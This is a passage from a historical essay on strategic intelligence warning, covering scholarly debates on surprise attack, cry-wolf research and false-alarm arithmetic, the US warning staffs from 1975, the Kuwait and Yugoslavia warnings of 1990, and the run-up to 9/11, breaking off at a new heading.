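Israel created new institutions after the war, including the devil's advocate unit. Scholars were more doubtful that such changes would help. Handel (1977), in *The Yom Kippur War and the Inevitability of Surprise*, concluded that a surprise attack is always possible and that an army should plan as if it would get no warning. He still recommended many reforms, including having several agencies compete to interpret the enemy's intentions, using devil's advocates to challenge those agencies, and circulating information more freely.

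Handel also considered the problem of false alarms. He thought that a vulnerable country such as Israel should mobilise whenever it was in doubt, even at very high expense. It would then have to stay alert as mobilisations became frequent, and it would need elaborate criteria for telling real alarms from false ones, such as the enemy's radio traffic, the behaviour of foreign advisers, and whether more than one enemy was mobilising. These criteria would have helped Israel recognise the real alarm in 1973, but perhaps not in time. The Soviet families' departure, which finally persuaded Dayan, came two days before the attack, about as long as the reservists needed to mobilise.

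Military Strategy Magazine's *Michael Handel, October 7, and the Theory of Surprise* describes a further obstacle, Handel's risk paradox. The riskier an attack appears, the less the victim expects it, and the safer it becomes for the attacker. Analysts who correctly judge that the enemy is too weak to win a long war may wrongly infer that it won't attack. A new agency might make the same mistake, since it would also correctly judge the enemy to be weak.

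Betts was more pessimistic than Handel. He held that analysts had usually detected the relevant evidence before a major failure, and that leaders had often heard correct estimates and dismissed them. He argued that organisational reform could not cure this, because evidence would remain ambiguous and the reforms themselves would decay. He reviewed the most commonly proposed remedies, including worst-case analysis, devil's advocacy, merging agencies, and rewards and penalties for analysts. He found each either impractical, because leaders have so little time, or likely to create a new problem while solving an old one.

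In two failures that he cites, policymakers made opposite mistakes, and a rule designed to prevent either one would have encouraged the other. In October 1973 officials disregarded raw reports of preparations for war because finished intelligence had played down the possibility. In the Cyprus crisis of 1974, according to a Senate committee, policymakers paid too much attention to the latest raw reports and too little to finished analysis.

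Betts also compared reforms proposed in Israel with institutions the United States already had. Israelis suggested an intelligence adviser to the prime minister, a stronger research department in the foreign ministry and a central body to evaluate intelligence. The American equivalents were the Director of Central Intelligence, the State Department's research bureau and the Office of National Estimates, which lasted until 1973. None had saved the United States from surprise. American analysts depended on AMAN, which weakens the comparison but also shows that separate institutions do not guarantee independent judgments.

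Betts objected that competition between analysts helps bad arguments as well as good ones. A leader who is not an expert will find it hard to choose between rival advocates with equal skill and equal access, and may not have time to hear them anyway. Betts recalled that even as a junior member of the National Security Council staff, he never had time to read all the intelligence relevant to his work.

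Chan (1979), in *The Intelligence of Stupidity*, questioned the evidence reformers were using, warning that retrospective studies of surprise contain important biases. For example, scholars choose a war that came as a surprise and look back for the signs that preceded it, but they seldom study the occasions when similar signs appeared and no war followed. There are many more studies of October 1973 than of spring 1973. Contrary to Handel's advice, Chan also thought that a plural system of agencies was unlikely to remove the causes of past surprises and might add to them. He argued that accuracy alone is the wrong test of a warning, because its value depends on the policy it serves.

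An obvious reply to all three is that a reform that halved the number of misses can be worth having even if surprise remains inevitable. Ben-Zvi makes the related point that surprise is relative. Dayan's reinforcements did not stop the first Syrian advance, but the defenders were better off with 188 tanks than with 70. Proctor offers a different reply in his 2024 monograph. He argues that ordinary analysts settle on the most likely outcome and maintain an agreed line, whereas warning requires a mindset focused on what is possible. If he is right, a separate unit could produce judgments that the rest of the system would not.

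Neither reply addresses Betts's claim about leaders. American intelligence predicted Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, including its approximate timing, and the government made the prediction public. Yet The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails* judges that the policy response did not match the clarity or urgency of the warning. Betts had kept to his view. The CIA's *Enemies of Intelligence*, a review of his later book of that name, describes him as particularly critical, with good reason, of people who think better analytic procedures can prevent failure.

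### Testing the cry-wolf effect

One country's history is not enough to show whether false alarms reduce the response to later warnings. Shlomo Breznitz, an Israeli psychologist, tested the idea in laboratory experiments, which he published in *Cry Wolf* (1984). In the basic design, the experimenter told participants to expect an electric shock, cancelled it, and then repeated the threat. Participants showed less fear the second time. Breznitz called this the false-alarm effect and found it fairly strong and reliable.

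In later experiments participants could also act to protect themselves. They could do so at any time in the three minutes before the shock, which were divided by three successive warnings. Most of those who protected themselves did so immediately after the first warning. False alarms had affected both fear and protective behaviour, and Breznitz wanted to see whether he could separate the two effects. He suspected that this depended on the timing of the decision, so in the next experiment he used his instructions to put participants under time pressure.

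The early decisions are a problem for a warning staff that plans to make its warnings more urgent in stages, as Patton recommended for the Watch Committee. If recipients decide what to do at the first notice, a more urgent one may not make them reconsider. But the participants in these experiments were waiting for a shock at a known time, while a government receives new evidence and its officials argue about it.

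How afraid people are is also an imperfect measure of whether they believe a threat. In *Termination of a stressful task reduces fear of an approaching shock*, Hess and Breznitz had earlier made 96 people wait six minutes for an unavoidable shock. Half of them also had to do a stressful task, which ended 30 seconds before the shock was due. This group's heart rates then indicated less fear, although nobody had given them a reason to doubt the shock was coming. If relief alone can calm people, a participant who is calmer after a cancelled threat may still believe the next threat.

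Tornado warnings offer evidence from outside the laboratory. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, by Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009), examined tornadoes in the United States between 1986 and 2004. It compared areas by their false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that no tornado followed. Tornadoes killed and injured more people where the ratio was higher, after allowing for other differences. An increase of one standard deviation raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent. This is the best evidence for a cry-wolf effect with serious consequences, although Simmons and Sutter inferred people's behaviour from the casualties.

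Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States for *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019) and came to the opposite conclusion. A county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether its residents took protective action. People who believed that false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to say that they took shelter. Residents also overestimated the warnings' accuracy. Survey answers may differ from what people do when a siren sounds, so neither study refutes the other.

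Part of the disagreement may come from what people count as a false alarm. PrepareCenter's *False alarms and near misses* (2023), a briefing note on hazard warnings, reports that the public can confuse false alarms with near misses, and that people understand the term "false alarm" in widely different ways. If a tornado passes five miles from a house, the forecaster will count the warning as correct, but the householder may not. PrepareCenter advises authorities to explain why false alarms and near misses happen, and to say what they do not know about a threat.

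People seem to stop responding when alarms are almost constant. In July 2012, three intruders broke into the Y-12 nuclear facility at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and set off an alarm. Security officers ignored it because the site had hundreds of false alarms every month. A strategic warning unit's readers, by contrast, may hear an alarm only once in several years, and from a person they know. Nobody has run a comparable study on presidents or prime ministers.

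### The arithmetic of rare attacks

Rare events make even a good warning unit look unreliable, whatever the psychology of its readers. Suppose, to use invented figures, that an attack comes on average once in 200 quarters, or 50 years. The unit detects 80 per cent of attacks. It also raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of quiet quarters. Over 1,000 quarters, or 250 years, its average record would look like this:

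| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack coming | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| No attack coming | 49.75 | 945.25 | 995 |
| Total | 53.75 | 946.25 | 1,000 |

Only 4 of the 53.75 alarms are true, so about 93 per cent are false, compared with about 75 per cent of American tornado warnings. This is despite the unit raising a false alarm in only one quiet quarter in 20. A true alarm comes about every 62 years, so an official who served for 20 years would hear about four alarms and would have nearly a three in four chance of never hearing a true one.

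The alarms are still informative. An alarm raises the chance of attack about fifteenfold, from 0.5 per cent to 7.4 per cent, and a quarter without one lowers it to about 0.1 per cent. If acting on an alarm costs C and would avert a loss of L when an attack is coming, the average benefit is 0.0744 × L, so a leader should act if L is more than 13.4 times C.

For the spring of 1973, this would mean that a 10-million-dollar alert was worthwhile if it could avert more than 134 million dollars of damage in the event of war. A successful invasion would have cost Israel far more. Besides costing money, however, mobilisation can make a country look like the aggressor, which seriously worried Dayan and Meir in October, and it may lead a frightened neighbour to attack first.

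A unit can issue fewer alarms, as an American warning officer did in the 2000s, but it will then miss more attacks. Suppose a stricter unit raises false alarms in only 1 per cent of quiet quarters and detects 50 per cent of attacks. About one in five of its alarms is right. Leaders who act on every alarm still do better with the original unit if the averted loss is more than about 28 times the cost of acting.

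The cry-wolf effect can reverse that result. If leaders act on all the stricter unit's alarms but only half of the original unit's, they will be ready for 50 per cent of attacks with the stricter unit and 40 per cent with the original. They will also spend less responding to the stricter unit's alarms. How many alarms a unit should raise therefore depends partly on how its readers respond to false ones, and the tornado studies provide conflicting evidence on that.

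Leaders also have to guess how good their unit is. Compare the original unit, which has a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, with one that has a rate of 10 per cent and detects the same share of attacks. The difference matters. An alarm from the worse unit is right only 3.9 per cent of the time, and acting on it pays only if the averted loss is about 26 times the cost. But suppose all that a leader has to go on is a record of three false alarms in 12 quiet years, or 48 quarters. The relative likelihood of that record is

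(0.05³ × 0.95⁴⁵) ÷ (0.10³ × 0.90⁴⁵) ≈ 1.4

The record favours the better unit by only 1.4 to 1. A leader who initially thought the two equally likely should now put the chance that he has the better one at 59 per cent. It would take about 45 quiet years, on average, to reach odds of 20 to 1. No leader stays in office long enough to learn much about a unit in this way, so the record alone could hardly justify either dismissing the unit after three false alarms or keeping it.

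A forecaster who never warns will have a better record than either unit. Betts repeats a story about an official in the British Foreign Office's research department from 1903 to 1950, who denied every prediction of war that colleagues brought him year after year and boasted that he "was only wrong twice". An analyst who always said that war was unlikely would also have been right in May 1973, so Meir could learn little from AMAN's success that month about whether it would recognise a real attack.

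All these figures assume that the false-alarm rate is fixed and that attacks come at random, but neither assumption holds for an intelligent enemy. Breznitz distinguished naive dangers from cynical ones and argued that false alarms increase the power of both to surprise. A storm is a naive danger because it does not plan its false alarms. A cynical danger, such as an enemy army, can stage exercises until the victim stops reacting and then attack. Sadat claimed to have done something like this, and if he was telling the truth, he was partly responsible for AMAN's good record in the spring.

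### Warnings that prevent their own confirmation

In practice no government could fill in the table above, because a warning that prevents an attack may never be confirmed. Avi Shlaim, a historian whom Betts quotes, pointed out in a 1976 article on the Yom Kippur War that such a success may even discredit the analysts, since their prediction will have proved false.

The invented figures show how badly this could distort a record. Suppose the government's response persuades the attacker to give up after two of the four true alarms in 1,000 quarters, and an attack follows the other two. The government sees two confirmed alarms out of 53.75, so the unit seems to be right 3.7 per cent of the time, half its real accuracy. A leader who believed that figure would act only if the averted loss were at least about 27 times the cost of responding, and might ignore alarms that deserved a response.

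Now suppose the response always persuades the attacker to give up. Over 250 years, the unit would prevent four wars but appear to have failed completely. Its record would contain almost 54 unconfirmed alarms and no confirmed ones, and the only attack would be the one it missed.

A poor unit can use the same reasoning to present any false alarm as an attack it prevented. Until the enemy's archives open, analysts can at least check whether the enemy's preparations went beyond what an exercise needed and whether they stopped soon after the mobilisation became visible. Both signs would support the unit's claim, although the enemy might have stopped for other reasons.

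A successful warning may only delay an attack. If the Israeli alert did lead Sadat to postpone a war in the spring of 1973, Israel gained about five months. Egypt received Soviet missiles during that time. Israel ended its alert in August, and by late that month, according to Ben-Zvi, Sadat had concluded that his army was as strong as it would get.

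## 1975–2001: the Strategic Warning Staff and the National Intelligence Officer for Warning

In September 1973, a month before the Yom Kippur War, William Colby became Director of Central Intelligence, the official who ran the CIA and led the other intelligence agencies. Three months earlier, Henry Kissinger had told him that warning was more a political problem than a military one, and Colby had agreed. Colby oversaw the replacement of the National Indications Center, a reform that James Marchio reconstructs from declassified papers in *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges* (2026).

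The agencies' failure to foresee the war put pressure on Colby to act, and India's nuclear test in May 1974, which they had not expected either, added to it. Their own review concluded that the government had lost the chance to try diplomacy before the test. In August, Kissinger complained that after every crisis he could read the intelligence that had been available, but that too often it had not reached him or the president.

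Colby planned separate arrangements for two kinds of warning. A small staff would handle what officials called "big-W" warning, watching for military attacks that threatened the United States or its allies. He introduced a document called the Alert Memorandum for "small-w" warning, which covered lesser wars and political crises. Like Grabo, he held that policymakers have not been warned unless somebody tells them so. Colby admitted that nobody could draw an exact line between the two kinds. William Hyland of the State Department gave the example of Yugoslavia, which was not an American ally, though a Soviet attack on it would be a major concern in Washington.

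The agencies also disagreed about who should control the staff. Lieutenant General Daniel Graham, the new head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, wanted his agency to run strategic warning on Colby's behalf. The other agencies gave him little support. Colby put the staff in the Pentagon but kept it responsible to himself.

Directive 1/5, Colby's order on strategic warning, took effect on 3 March 1975. It required the Strategic Warning Staff to look for signs that the Soviet Union, the Warsaw Pact, China or North Korea was considering military action beyond its borders, or using its forces in ways that might lead to a confrontation with the United States. The staff's head, Lieutenant General Lincoln Faurer, could send a "strategic warning notice" to Colby, who would decide whether to alert the president. Faurer expected to have ten analysts from the main agencies. The staff sat near the command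 centre that would direct any American military response, which suited its focus on war, but across the Potomac from the CIA's headquarters in Langley, Virginia, where much of the government's political and economic analysis took place.

### The staff and the Alert Memorandum

The staff sent collectors a weekly list of matters to watch, and wrote a monthly report for the director and the old Watch Report's readers. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officer, reportedly read the monthly report closely. In its first two months the staff found no reason to issue a strategic warning notice. Colby's deputy praised it for keeping to big-W subjects. The staff also tried new methods, including using Bayes' theorem to chart the estimated chance of a North Korean attack. In October 1975 it had no analysts from the State Department, the Army or the Navy.

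In June 1976 a senior CIA research official argued that the staff was not equipped to give strategic warning, and that this was in any case the responsibility of all the agencies. Three officials with experience of warning replied that the staff's purpose was to take a second look. It was the one place where analysts could concentrate on indicators without also having to write about current events.

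Alert Memoranda followed a more elaborate procedure than the staff's notices. The head of any member agency could propose one, as could a senior intelligence or foreign affairs official. A National Intelligence Officer, one of the senior officials who led the agencies' joint work on a region or subject, normally prepared and coordinated the text. The director then issued it to the senior White House group that managed crises. In February 1975, for example, Colby sent Kissinger a memorandum on the Lebanese-Israeli border. Colby worried that serious fighting there could upset American diplomacy over the Golan Heights and the Palestinians. Kissinger's Middle East director added a note that the threat was "very real".

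A State Department representative asked what such a memorandum would add to the briefings his colleagues already received every day. Another official answered that a daily bulletin might cover fifteen or twenty situations, while a memorandum drew attention to a single one. Staff of the chairman of the Joint Chiefs agreed in July 1975. They said he seldom learned anything new from the memoranda, but he read every one, and they focused his attention. The agencies had issued fifteen in the first year, and his staff thought the memoranda would soon lose their effect if the agencies issued many more.

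The agencies never settled how much coordination a warning needed. Robert Ellsworth, an assistant secretary of defense, hoped they would choose speed over thorough coordination, and his colleagues generally agreed. But a review of the memoranda later that year recommended involving more agencies in the drafting and, if time allowed, asking embassies for comments. These steps might improve a warning but would also delay it.

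Colby was pleased with the results. He conceded in his memoirs that there had been some cries of "Wolf", but claimed that leaders had taken other warnings seriously enough to prevent the predicted event. He may have been right, but he was judging his own system, and the alarms were unconfirmed.

The system soon lost momentum anyway. Colby left in January 1976, the agencies had two more directors in little more than a year, and congressional investigations took up their attention. The agencies issued no Alert Memoranda between August 1976 and late 1978, while unrest spread in Iran.

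### A single officer responsible for warning

A House of Representatives intelligence committee studied the warning system in 1978 and reported in August that both intelligence officials and policymakers paid too little attention to warning. It recommended more training, better analytic tools and a senior official to lead the work. The director, Stansfield Turner, created the post of National Intelligence Officer for Warning in October. In November, the New York Times reported that President Carter had complained about the failure to predict the turmoil in Iran. His complaint came after the post was created, but it may have strengthened the case for giving its holder real authority.

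A 1981 CIA memorandum, *Quo Vadis the Strategic Warning Staff*, quotes the officer's powers from the version of Directive 1/5 that Turner issued in May 1979. The officer oversaw analysis that might provide warning, sought alternatives to the accepted interpretation, advised on what collectors should look for and supervised the Strategic Warning Staff. Normally he recommended a warning to the director, who decided whether to send it to the president. If time was short, the officer could warn the president and the National Security Council directly and inform the director at the same time.

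On paper, the officer had considerable independence, more than Faurer had been given. But he had few analysts of his own, and under the directive he was to rely on existing organisations as far as possible. The regional National Intelligence Officers remained responsible for warning in their own areas and had to review possible crises with the other agencies at least once a month. Everyone else in the agencies also had a duty to detect threats. In Gentry and Gordon's later terms, this was a hybrid system, in which a specialist encouraged and checked the warnings of people who did not work for him.

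Turner also widened the officer's job to include helping the government avoid surprise from any foreign event of major importance to national security, though strategic warning still meant warning of hostilities that might involve American forces. Alert Memoranda resumed. Marchio cites the historian Philip Davies, who counts the warnings about the Polish political crisis, the start of the Iran-Iraq War and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan among the system's successes.

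### What troubled the staff in 1981

The Strategic Warning Staff did not adapt to this wider task. In the 1981 memorandum, the assistant warning officer proposed abolishing it. He acknowledged that it had done excellent work on the Soviet Union and China, and that Afghanistan and Poland had kept it busy in 1979 and 1980. But it had done "little or nothing" about other places, and 24 of the 31 Alert Memoranda issued since the warning officer's post began were about those places. Marchio counts only 23 memoranda over roughly the same period, so the proportion is uncertain, but the staff was clearly not covering much of the warning work.

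The staff had twelve professionals, and the warning officer, who had to follow the whole world, had two. Turner had tried to correct this imbalance in 1979. His options ranged from expanding the staff to 28 people, with a daily report, to closing it. He chose to move two professionals and a clerk to the warning officer, but the transfer never happened. The warning officer evidently had too little influence to obtain even the three positions Turner had approved.

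Distance made matters worse. Turner had left the staff in the Pentagon, partly for historical reasons, while the warning officer and the regional officers worked at Langley. The staff and the officers had to communicate by secure telephone or take a shuttle bus.

The staff also had a poor reputation. Colleagues often described analysts who specialised in strategic warning as "sitting around waiting for World War III". This is better evidence that quiet years harmed warning units than anything in the surviving criticism of the Watch Committee. The complaint was that the staff watched for an event that never came, while the surprises that embarrassed the agencies happened elsewhere. The memorandum mentions no false alarms, so it is not evidence of a cry-wolf effect. Its author also had a motive to stress that the staff was irrelevant, because he wanted its positions for his own office.

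In a 1978 discussion of what abolishing the staff would mean, one official defended it as the director's "insurance" against another Pearl Harbor, much as Grabo had defended routine warning reports. By 1982 the staff's director was trying to broaden its purpose. He told his analysts to provide reasonable explanations of threatening situations that other publications had left out, a form of alternative analysis.

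The assistant warning officer wanted six generalists at Langley instead. They would study threats anywhere, question comfortable assumptions and publish alternative views for other analysts and, as a crisis approached, for policymakers too. William Casey, Turner's successor, adopted something close to this in October 1982, when he replaced the Strategic Warning Staff with a National Warning Staff under the warning officer. That ended the separate watch for a general war, which had begun with the Watch Committee 32 years earlier.

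### How the office understood warning

In October 1983 the serving warning officer described his work in a talk at the National Security Agency. The published text, *Warning and Crisis Management* (1983), does not name him, but he had earlier directed the White House Situation Room. He distinguished two kinds of notice that would matter in 1990. A "warning of war" was a judgment that a state was preparing for war and either intended it or was on a course that risked it. It would be tentative, and the agencies would probably disagree about what the preparations meant. A "warning of attack" would come later and have to be more precise, because it concerned forces preparing for an imminent assault.

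He also described two ways the agencies could handle a possible threat. If analysts agreed early that it existed, it entered what he called the mainstream, with frequent reports, briefings and meetings. Otherwise it was likely to be sidetracked. A few analysts would go on worrying, but nobody would order the extra collection that might have produced evidence to change other people's minds. He thought informal contacts, such as telephone calls and lunches, often brought sidetracked warnings back to attention.

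Repeating a warning was also risky. A leader who heard several times about the same slowly growing threat would get used to it and assume that existing precautions were enough. Unlike the cry-wolf effect, this could happen even when the threat was real and no earlier warning had been false. Analysts therefore had to explain in each new warning what had changed, such as a closer date or better-prepared forces.

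He was more optimistic about false alarms. He counted a warning of a near miss as a success, and cited research suggesting that near misses make people more alert. He advised intelligence managers to explain near misses to readers, who would trust the agencies less if they mistook one for a false alarm. The advice is sound, but it would be hard to follow when nobody could yet tell whether an event had been a near miss or a false alarm.

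### Kuwait, 1990

Charles Allen was the National Intelligence Officer for Warning when Iraq threatened Kuwait. According to SourceWatch's *Charles E. Allen*, he had been with the CIA since 1958 and had been the National Intelligence Officer for counterterrorism in the mid-1980s.

Regional analysts had judged repeatedly over the previous year that Iraq was unlikely to start a war in the near term. According to a CIA guide to analysis, they made this judgment because they assumed Iraq needed several years to recover from its long war with Iran. Iraqi president Saddam Hussein was short of money and wanted higher oil prices. On 17 July he accused Kuwait of harmful oil practices and threatened to use force, according to the Air Force chronology in GulfLINK's *USAFE and the Gulf Crisis* (1996). The next day his foreign minister demanded that the Gulf states cancel Iraq's debts to them. By 23 July,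 Western military attachés were reporting 30,000 Iraqi troops near the border.

About a week before Iraq invaded Kuwait, Allen concluded that it was going to attack. He told Mitzel (1997), in an interview for the Air War College study *When Will We Listen?*, that he had relied mainly on images showing the preparations and on the number and position of the troops. He thought the force was much larger than Iraq needed to seize Kuwait's part of the Rumaylah oil field, which straddled the border. He reasoned that Iraq was either planning a much bigger operation or staging an elaborate bluff, and he rejected the bluff. He tried but failed to persuade other analysts and the president's national security team.

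There were other warnings. The same GulfLINK chronology records that American intelligence told the administration on 27 or 28 July that Iraq might invade, but it does not name the official who gave the warning. On 29 July, Iraq switched on its air defence radars. According to a summary of Bob Woodward's book *The Commanders*, Pat Lang, an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, wrote on 30 July that Saddam had moved more troops than a bluff required and therefore meant to use them. On 1 August, Lang sent an urgent warning that the attack would come that night or the next morning. Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August with about 100,000 soldiers and quickly occupied it.

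Most of the administration had thought Saddam was bluffing. Richard Haass, then the senior Middle East specialist on the National Security Council staff, recalls in *Desert Storm, the Last Classic War* (2015) that he and most of his colleagues thought the troops were there to pressure Kuwait into reducing its oil output. Bernard Trainor, a retired Marine general who co-wrote a history of the war, told PBS that officials had been convinced Saddam was only trying to intimidate Kuwait.

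They had some good reasons. King Hussein of Jordan and President Mubarak of Egypt were still assuring Washington on 31 July that Saddam's threats were bluster. Many specialists also believed that one Arab state would not invade another. Israeli intelligence had read Saddam's speeches earlier that year as an attempt to deter an Israeli attack. James Baker, the secretary of state, later wrote that no one could have foreseen a full invasion from a realistic calculation of Saddam's interests. American allies had worried that Washington might overreact.

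General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, objected more specifically to Lang's first message, which he regarded as a personal assessment because it contained no new hard information. Iraq's communications and munitions were also below the level he thought an attack would need, and its aircraft were not in place to support ground troops. Powell was in effect checking a list of indicators and finding important ones missing, while Lang and Allen were asking what the preparations Iraq had already made could be for.

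Both approaches are reasonable, and people who agree about the evidence can still draw different main conclusions from it. In an example with invented figures, an analyst considers three explanations before the build-up begins and then learns how large the force is.

| Explanation | Initial probability | Chance of so large a force if it is true | Revised probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full invasion | 10% | 90% | 30% |
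| Limited seizure of territory | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Bluff | 60% | 20% | 40% |

A bluff is still the most likely of the three, so an analyst whose job is to report the most likely outcome would tell the president that Saddam was probably bluffing. But the chance of some kind of attack has risen from 40 to 60 per cent, so a warning officer would report that an attack was more likely than not. The disagreement in 1990 went deeper, because Allen rejected the bluff altogether, but the example shows how a separate officer can be useful even if everyone reads the evidence the same way.

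### Whether earlier alarms counted against Allen

Allen told Mitzel that he had failed because analysts tend to explain away sudden changes in a state's behaviour, dismissing them as irrational or judging them from their own country's point of view. He also said that officials trusted the Arab leaders' personal knowledge of Saddam more than his analysis. He did not blame the cry-wolf effect, but he was giving his own account six years later and had little reason to bring up any false alarms of his own. However, neither Baker, in the passages of his memoirs that Mitzel quotes, nor Haass, in his recollections, gives false alarms as a reason for disbelief.

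Lang's experience also suggests that Allen's office was not the main obstacle. Lang, who did not work in a warning unit, drew the same conclusion from the size of the force, and Powell discounted it. Allen may have had a personal disadvantage. SourceWatch lists a reprimand of Allen by William Webster, the director in 1990, but that would have concerned Allen's conduct, not the accuracy of his warnings.

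The regional analysts' record probably did more harm. Each time they judged that Iraq would not go to war soon, they were right, as Israeli military intelligence had been in May 1973. A year of correct reassurance could make analysts and leaders more confident in an assumption that nobody had tested.

Mitzel argues that the warning could have come even sooner, because Saddam's public speeches alone should have made an invasion seem nearly certain by 17 July. This is too confident, since Saddam had directed much of his anger earlier that year at the United States and Israel, and in April he had threatened to burn half of Israel if it attacked Iraq. Anyone who took every speech as a statement of intent might have expected a conflict with Israel instead of an invasion of Kuwait. Allen told Mitzel that the speeches had not been a defining part of his analysis.

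Mitzel also contrasts 1990 with 1961, when Britain expected Iraq to invade Kuwait and sent troops first. He counts this as a correct warning, but no invasion followed, so it remains unconfirmed. The comparison does show that a government could act on such a warning. In 1990, a week was probably too short for the United States to move a large army to the Gulf, but Washington could have sent Saddam a clear threat.

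### Yugoslavia, 1990

The agencies issued another accurate warning in October 1990, this time through the ordinary channel, in a National Intelligence Estimate, their most formal joint assessment. They predicted that Yugoslavia, the country Hyland had used as an example in 1974, would stop functioning as a federal state within a year and probably dissolve within two. They also predicted that the breakup would be violent and that the United States could do little to prevent it.

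*Unheeded Warning of War* (Treverton and Miles, 2015) describes how this judgment got through coordination among the agencies. Marten van Heuven, the National Intelligence Officer for Europe, held a conference on Eastern Europe in late 1989 and noticed that something unusual was happening in Yugoslavia. He commissioned an estimate the following spring. The first draft concluded that the country would muddle through because the alternative was too terrible for its people, and especially its army officers, to allow. Van Heuven visited Belgrade, found this argument unconvincing and gave the work to another drafter. The agencies then reviewed the new draft and agreed to it without any dissenting footnotes.

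The estimate correctly identified most of the causes. It predicted that Serbian attempts to dominate the country would drive Croatia and Slovenia towards secession, and that Serbs in Croatia and Bosnia would fight for territory. But it wrongly predicted that the heaviest fighting would begin in Kosovo, was wrong about the speed of the collapse, and included too little about Bosnia, where the worst of the war took place.

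It had no apparent effect on policy. The administration was preparing to drive Iraq out of Kuwait and trying to keep the Soviet Union together. James Dobbins, then a senior State Department official for Europe, recalled that a crisis a year away looked like something to deal with later. European governments had dismissed earlier American concern and regarded the Balkans as their own responsibility. Several senior officials also knew Yugoslavia well, including Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, and Lawrence Eagleburger, the deputy secretary of state, who had both served there. Treverton and Miles suspect that this made them reluctant to believe that the country was finished.

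David Gompert, who was responsible for Europe on the National Security Council staff, had a different objection. He said the estimate confirmed what he already knew but gave him no course of action without horrible consequences. Dobbins wished it had identified points where American pressure might work. Van Heuven replied that an estimate was not supposed to measure the administration's policy. He also thought that adding options would have destroyed the agreement among the agencies. He was probably right about that, though a separate paper on how to manage a breakup might have met Gompert's objection without reopening the estimate.

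Policymakers who say years later that they knew all along may be protecting their reputations. At the time, Warren Zimmermann, the ambassador in Belgrade, feared that such a bleak prediction would discourage attempts to prevent the worst. For some leaders, however, inaction was a considered choice. Dick Cheney, who had been secretary of defense, still maintained in 2000 that Yugoslavia had not been strategically important enough to justify military intervention. The warning failed by Grabo's standard because it led to no action, but a decision to stay out could count as a response under the standard of the serving officers whom Proctor consulted.

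### Warning units and receptivity

The Kuwait case provides some support for having a separate warning officer. Allen judged the situation correctly when most regional specialists did not, and his position allowed him to argue with them. The support is limited because Lang reached the same judgment from an ordinary analytic post. Van Heuven also overturned a draft with a comfortable conclusion without belonging to a warning unit. All three were willing to abandon an established assumption. A warning office may have people willing to do this, but creating one does not guarantee it.

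The reasons for inaction had little to do with how the agencies organised warning. On Kuwait, leaders did not believe the warning. On Yugoslavia, many believed it, or said they did, but saw no acceptable response. Allen's warning came about a week before the invasion of Kuwait, which left little time to act. The Yugoslav estimate came about eight months before the fighting in Slovenia, but the longer lead time did not solve the problem, because busy officials could put the estimate aside.

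Gentry and Gordon also cite the Yugoslav estimate as an accurate but unwelcome warning. *Does Strategic Warning Intelligence Matter?*, Manosevitz's review of their book, reports that they want a small unit of senior analysts that can bypass normal coordination. Manosevitz objects that they do not explain how such a unit would avoid groupthink or the selective use of evidence. Bypassing coordination would also have made little difference in these two cases, because Allen could already put his view to senior officials and the agencies had agreed on the Yugoslav warning without weakening it. The proposal would be more useful where a correct minority could not issue its judgment at all, as Grabo believed had often happened.

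### The post after Kuwait

Allen failed to persuade the administration, but he was still the warning officer in October 1991, when he gave a statement to the Senate Intelligence Committee. A task force examined the warning system in 1992, but the best-documented change after Kuwait came from Douglas MacEachin, who led the CIA's analysts from 1993 to 1995. MacEachin focused on the untested belief that Iraq needed years to recover from its war with Iran. His recommendations on warning led the CIA's analysts to change how they dealt with uncertainty in general.

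During the same decade the agencies produced new manuals and courses on analytic methods, and in 2000 the CIA opened the Sherman Kent School to train analysts. Much of this training taught ordinary analysts to question assumptions and consider alternatives. The need for someone to do this had been part of the case for a separate warning staff. Casey used to say that "warning is everyone's business", and the reforms of the 1990s moved further in that direction. They may have given the warning officer better-prepared colleagues, but they also made it easier to argue that the agencies no longer needed him.

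In 2001 the post still had a small interagency staff, and the Alert Memorandum was still its main means of sending a warning. The post would last another ten years. On paper the officer remained close to the director, but the office had never regained a separate watch staff, even one as small as the twelve analysts of the old Strategic Warning Staff, and its most famous correct warning had not changed policy. The wider system also still missed the kind of event that Colby had set out to catch. Marchio includes India's 1998 nuclear tests among the events for which critics faulted the agencies' warning. India's first test, in 1974, had helped bring about Colby's reforms.

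## 2001–2010: the 9/11 Commission's call to institutionalize imagination and the CIA Red Cell

By 2001 responsibility for warning of terrorist attacks had passed from the National Intelligence Officer for Warning to the CIA's Counterterrorist Center, which combined analysis of terrorist groups with operations against them. On 11 September 2001, nineteen members of al-Qaeda, Osama bin Laden's Islamist organisation, hijacked four airliners and crashed three of them into the World Trade Center in New York and the Pentagon. Nearly 3,000 people died. The official inquiry, the 9/11 Commission, published its report in 2004. Chapter 11, *Foresight-and Hindsight*, blames failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management. In discussing imagination, it argues for making the anticipation of surprise part of a government's routine.

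The agencies had given general strategic warning. A National Intelligence Estimate of July 1995 predicted terrorist attacks inside the United States and listed the White House, the Capitol, Wall Street and civil aviation among the vulnerable targets. A 1997 update mentioned bin Laden in only three sentences and did not mention al-Qaeda, although the agencies had learned by then that he led his own terrorist group. They produced no further estimate on terrorism before the 9/11 attacks.

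Analysts wrote good papers on particular aspects of al-Qaeda and many short articles for senior officials' morning briefings. One of these articles, in August 2001, was titled "Bin Ladin Determined to Strike in the US". But nobody described Bin Ladin's whole strategy or forced the government to debate how serious the threat was. The Counterterrorist Center set up a branch for strategic assessments in July 2001, but it struggled to find about ten analysts for the branch, whose new chief started work on 10 September.

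Presidents Clinton and Bush both told the Commission they had understood the danger, but the Commission doubted they had grasped how many people al-Qaeda might kill, or how soon. Before 11 September 2001, al-Qaeda and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans. Even Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, who had complained for months that the government was not taking al-Qaeda seriously, wrote on 4 September of an attack that might kill hundreds of Americans.

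### Aircraft as weapons

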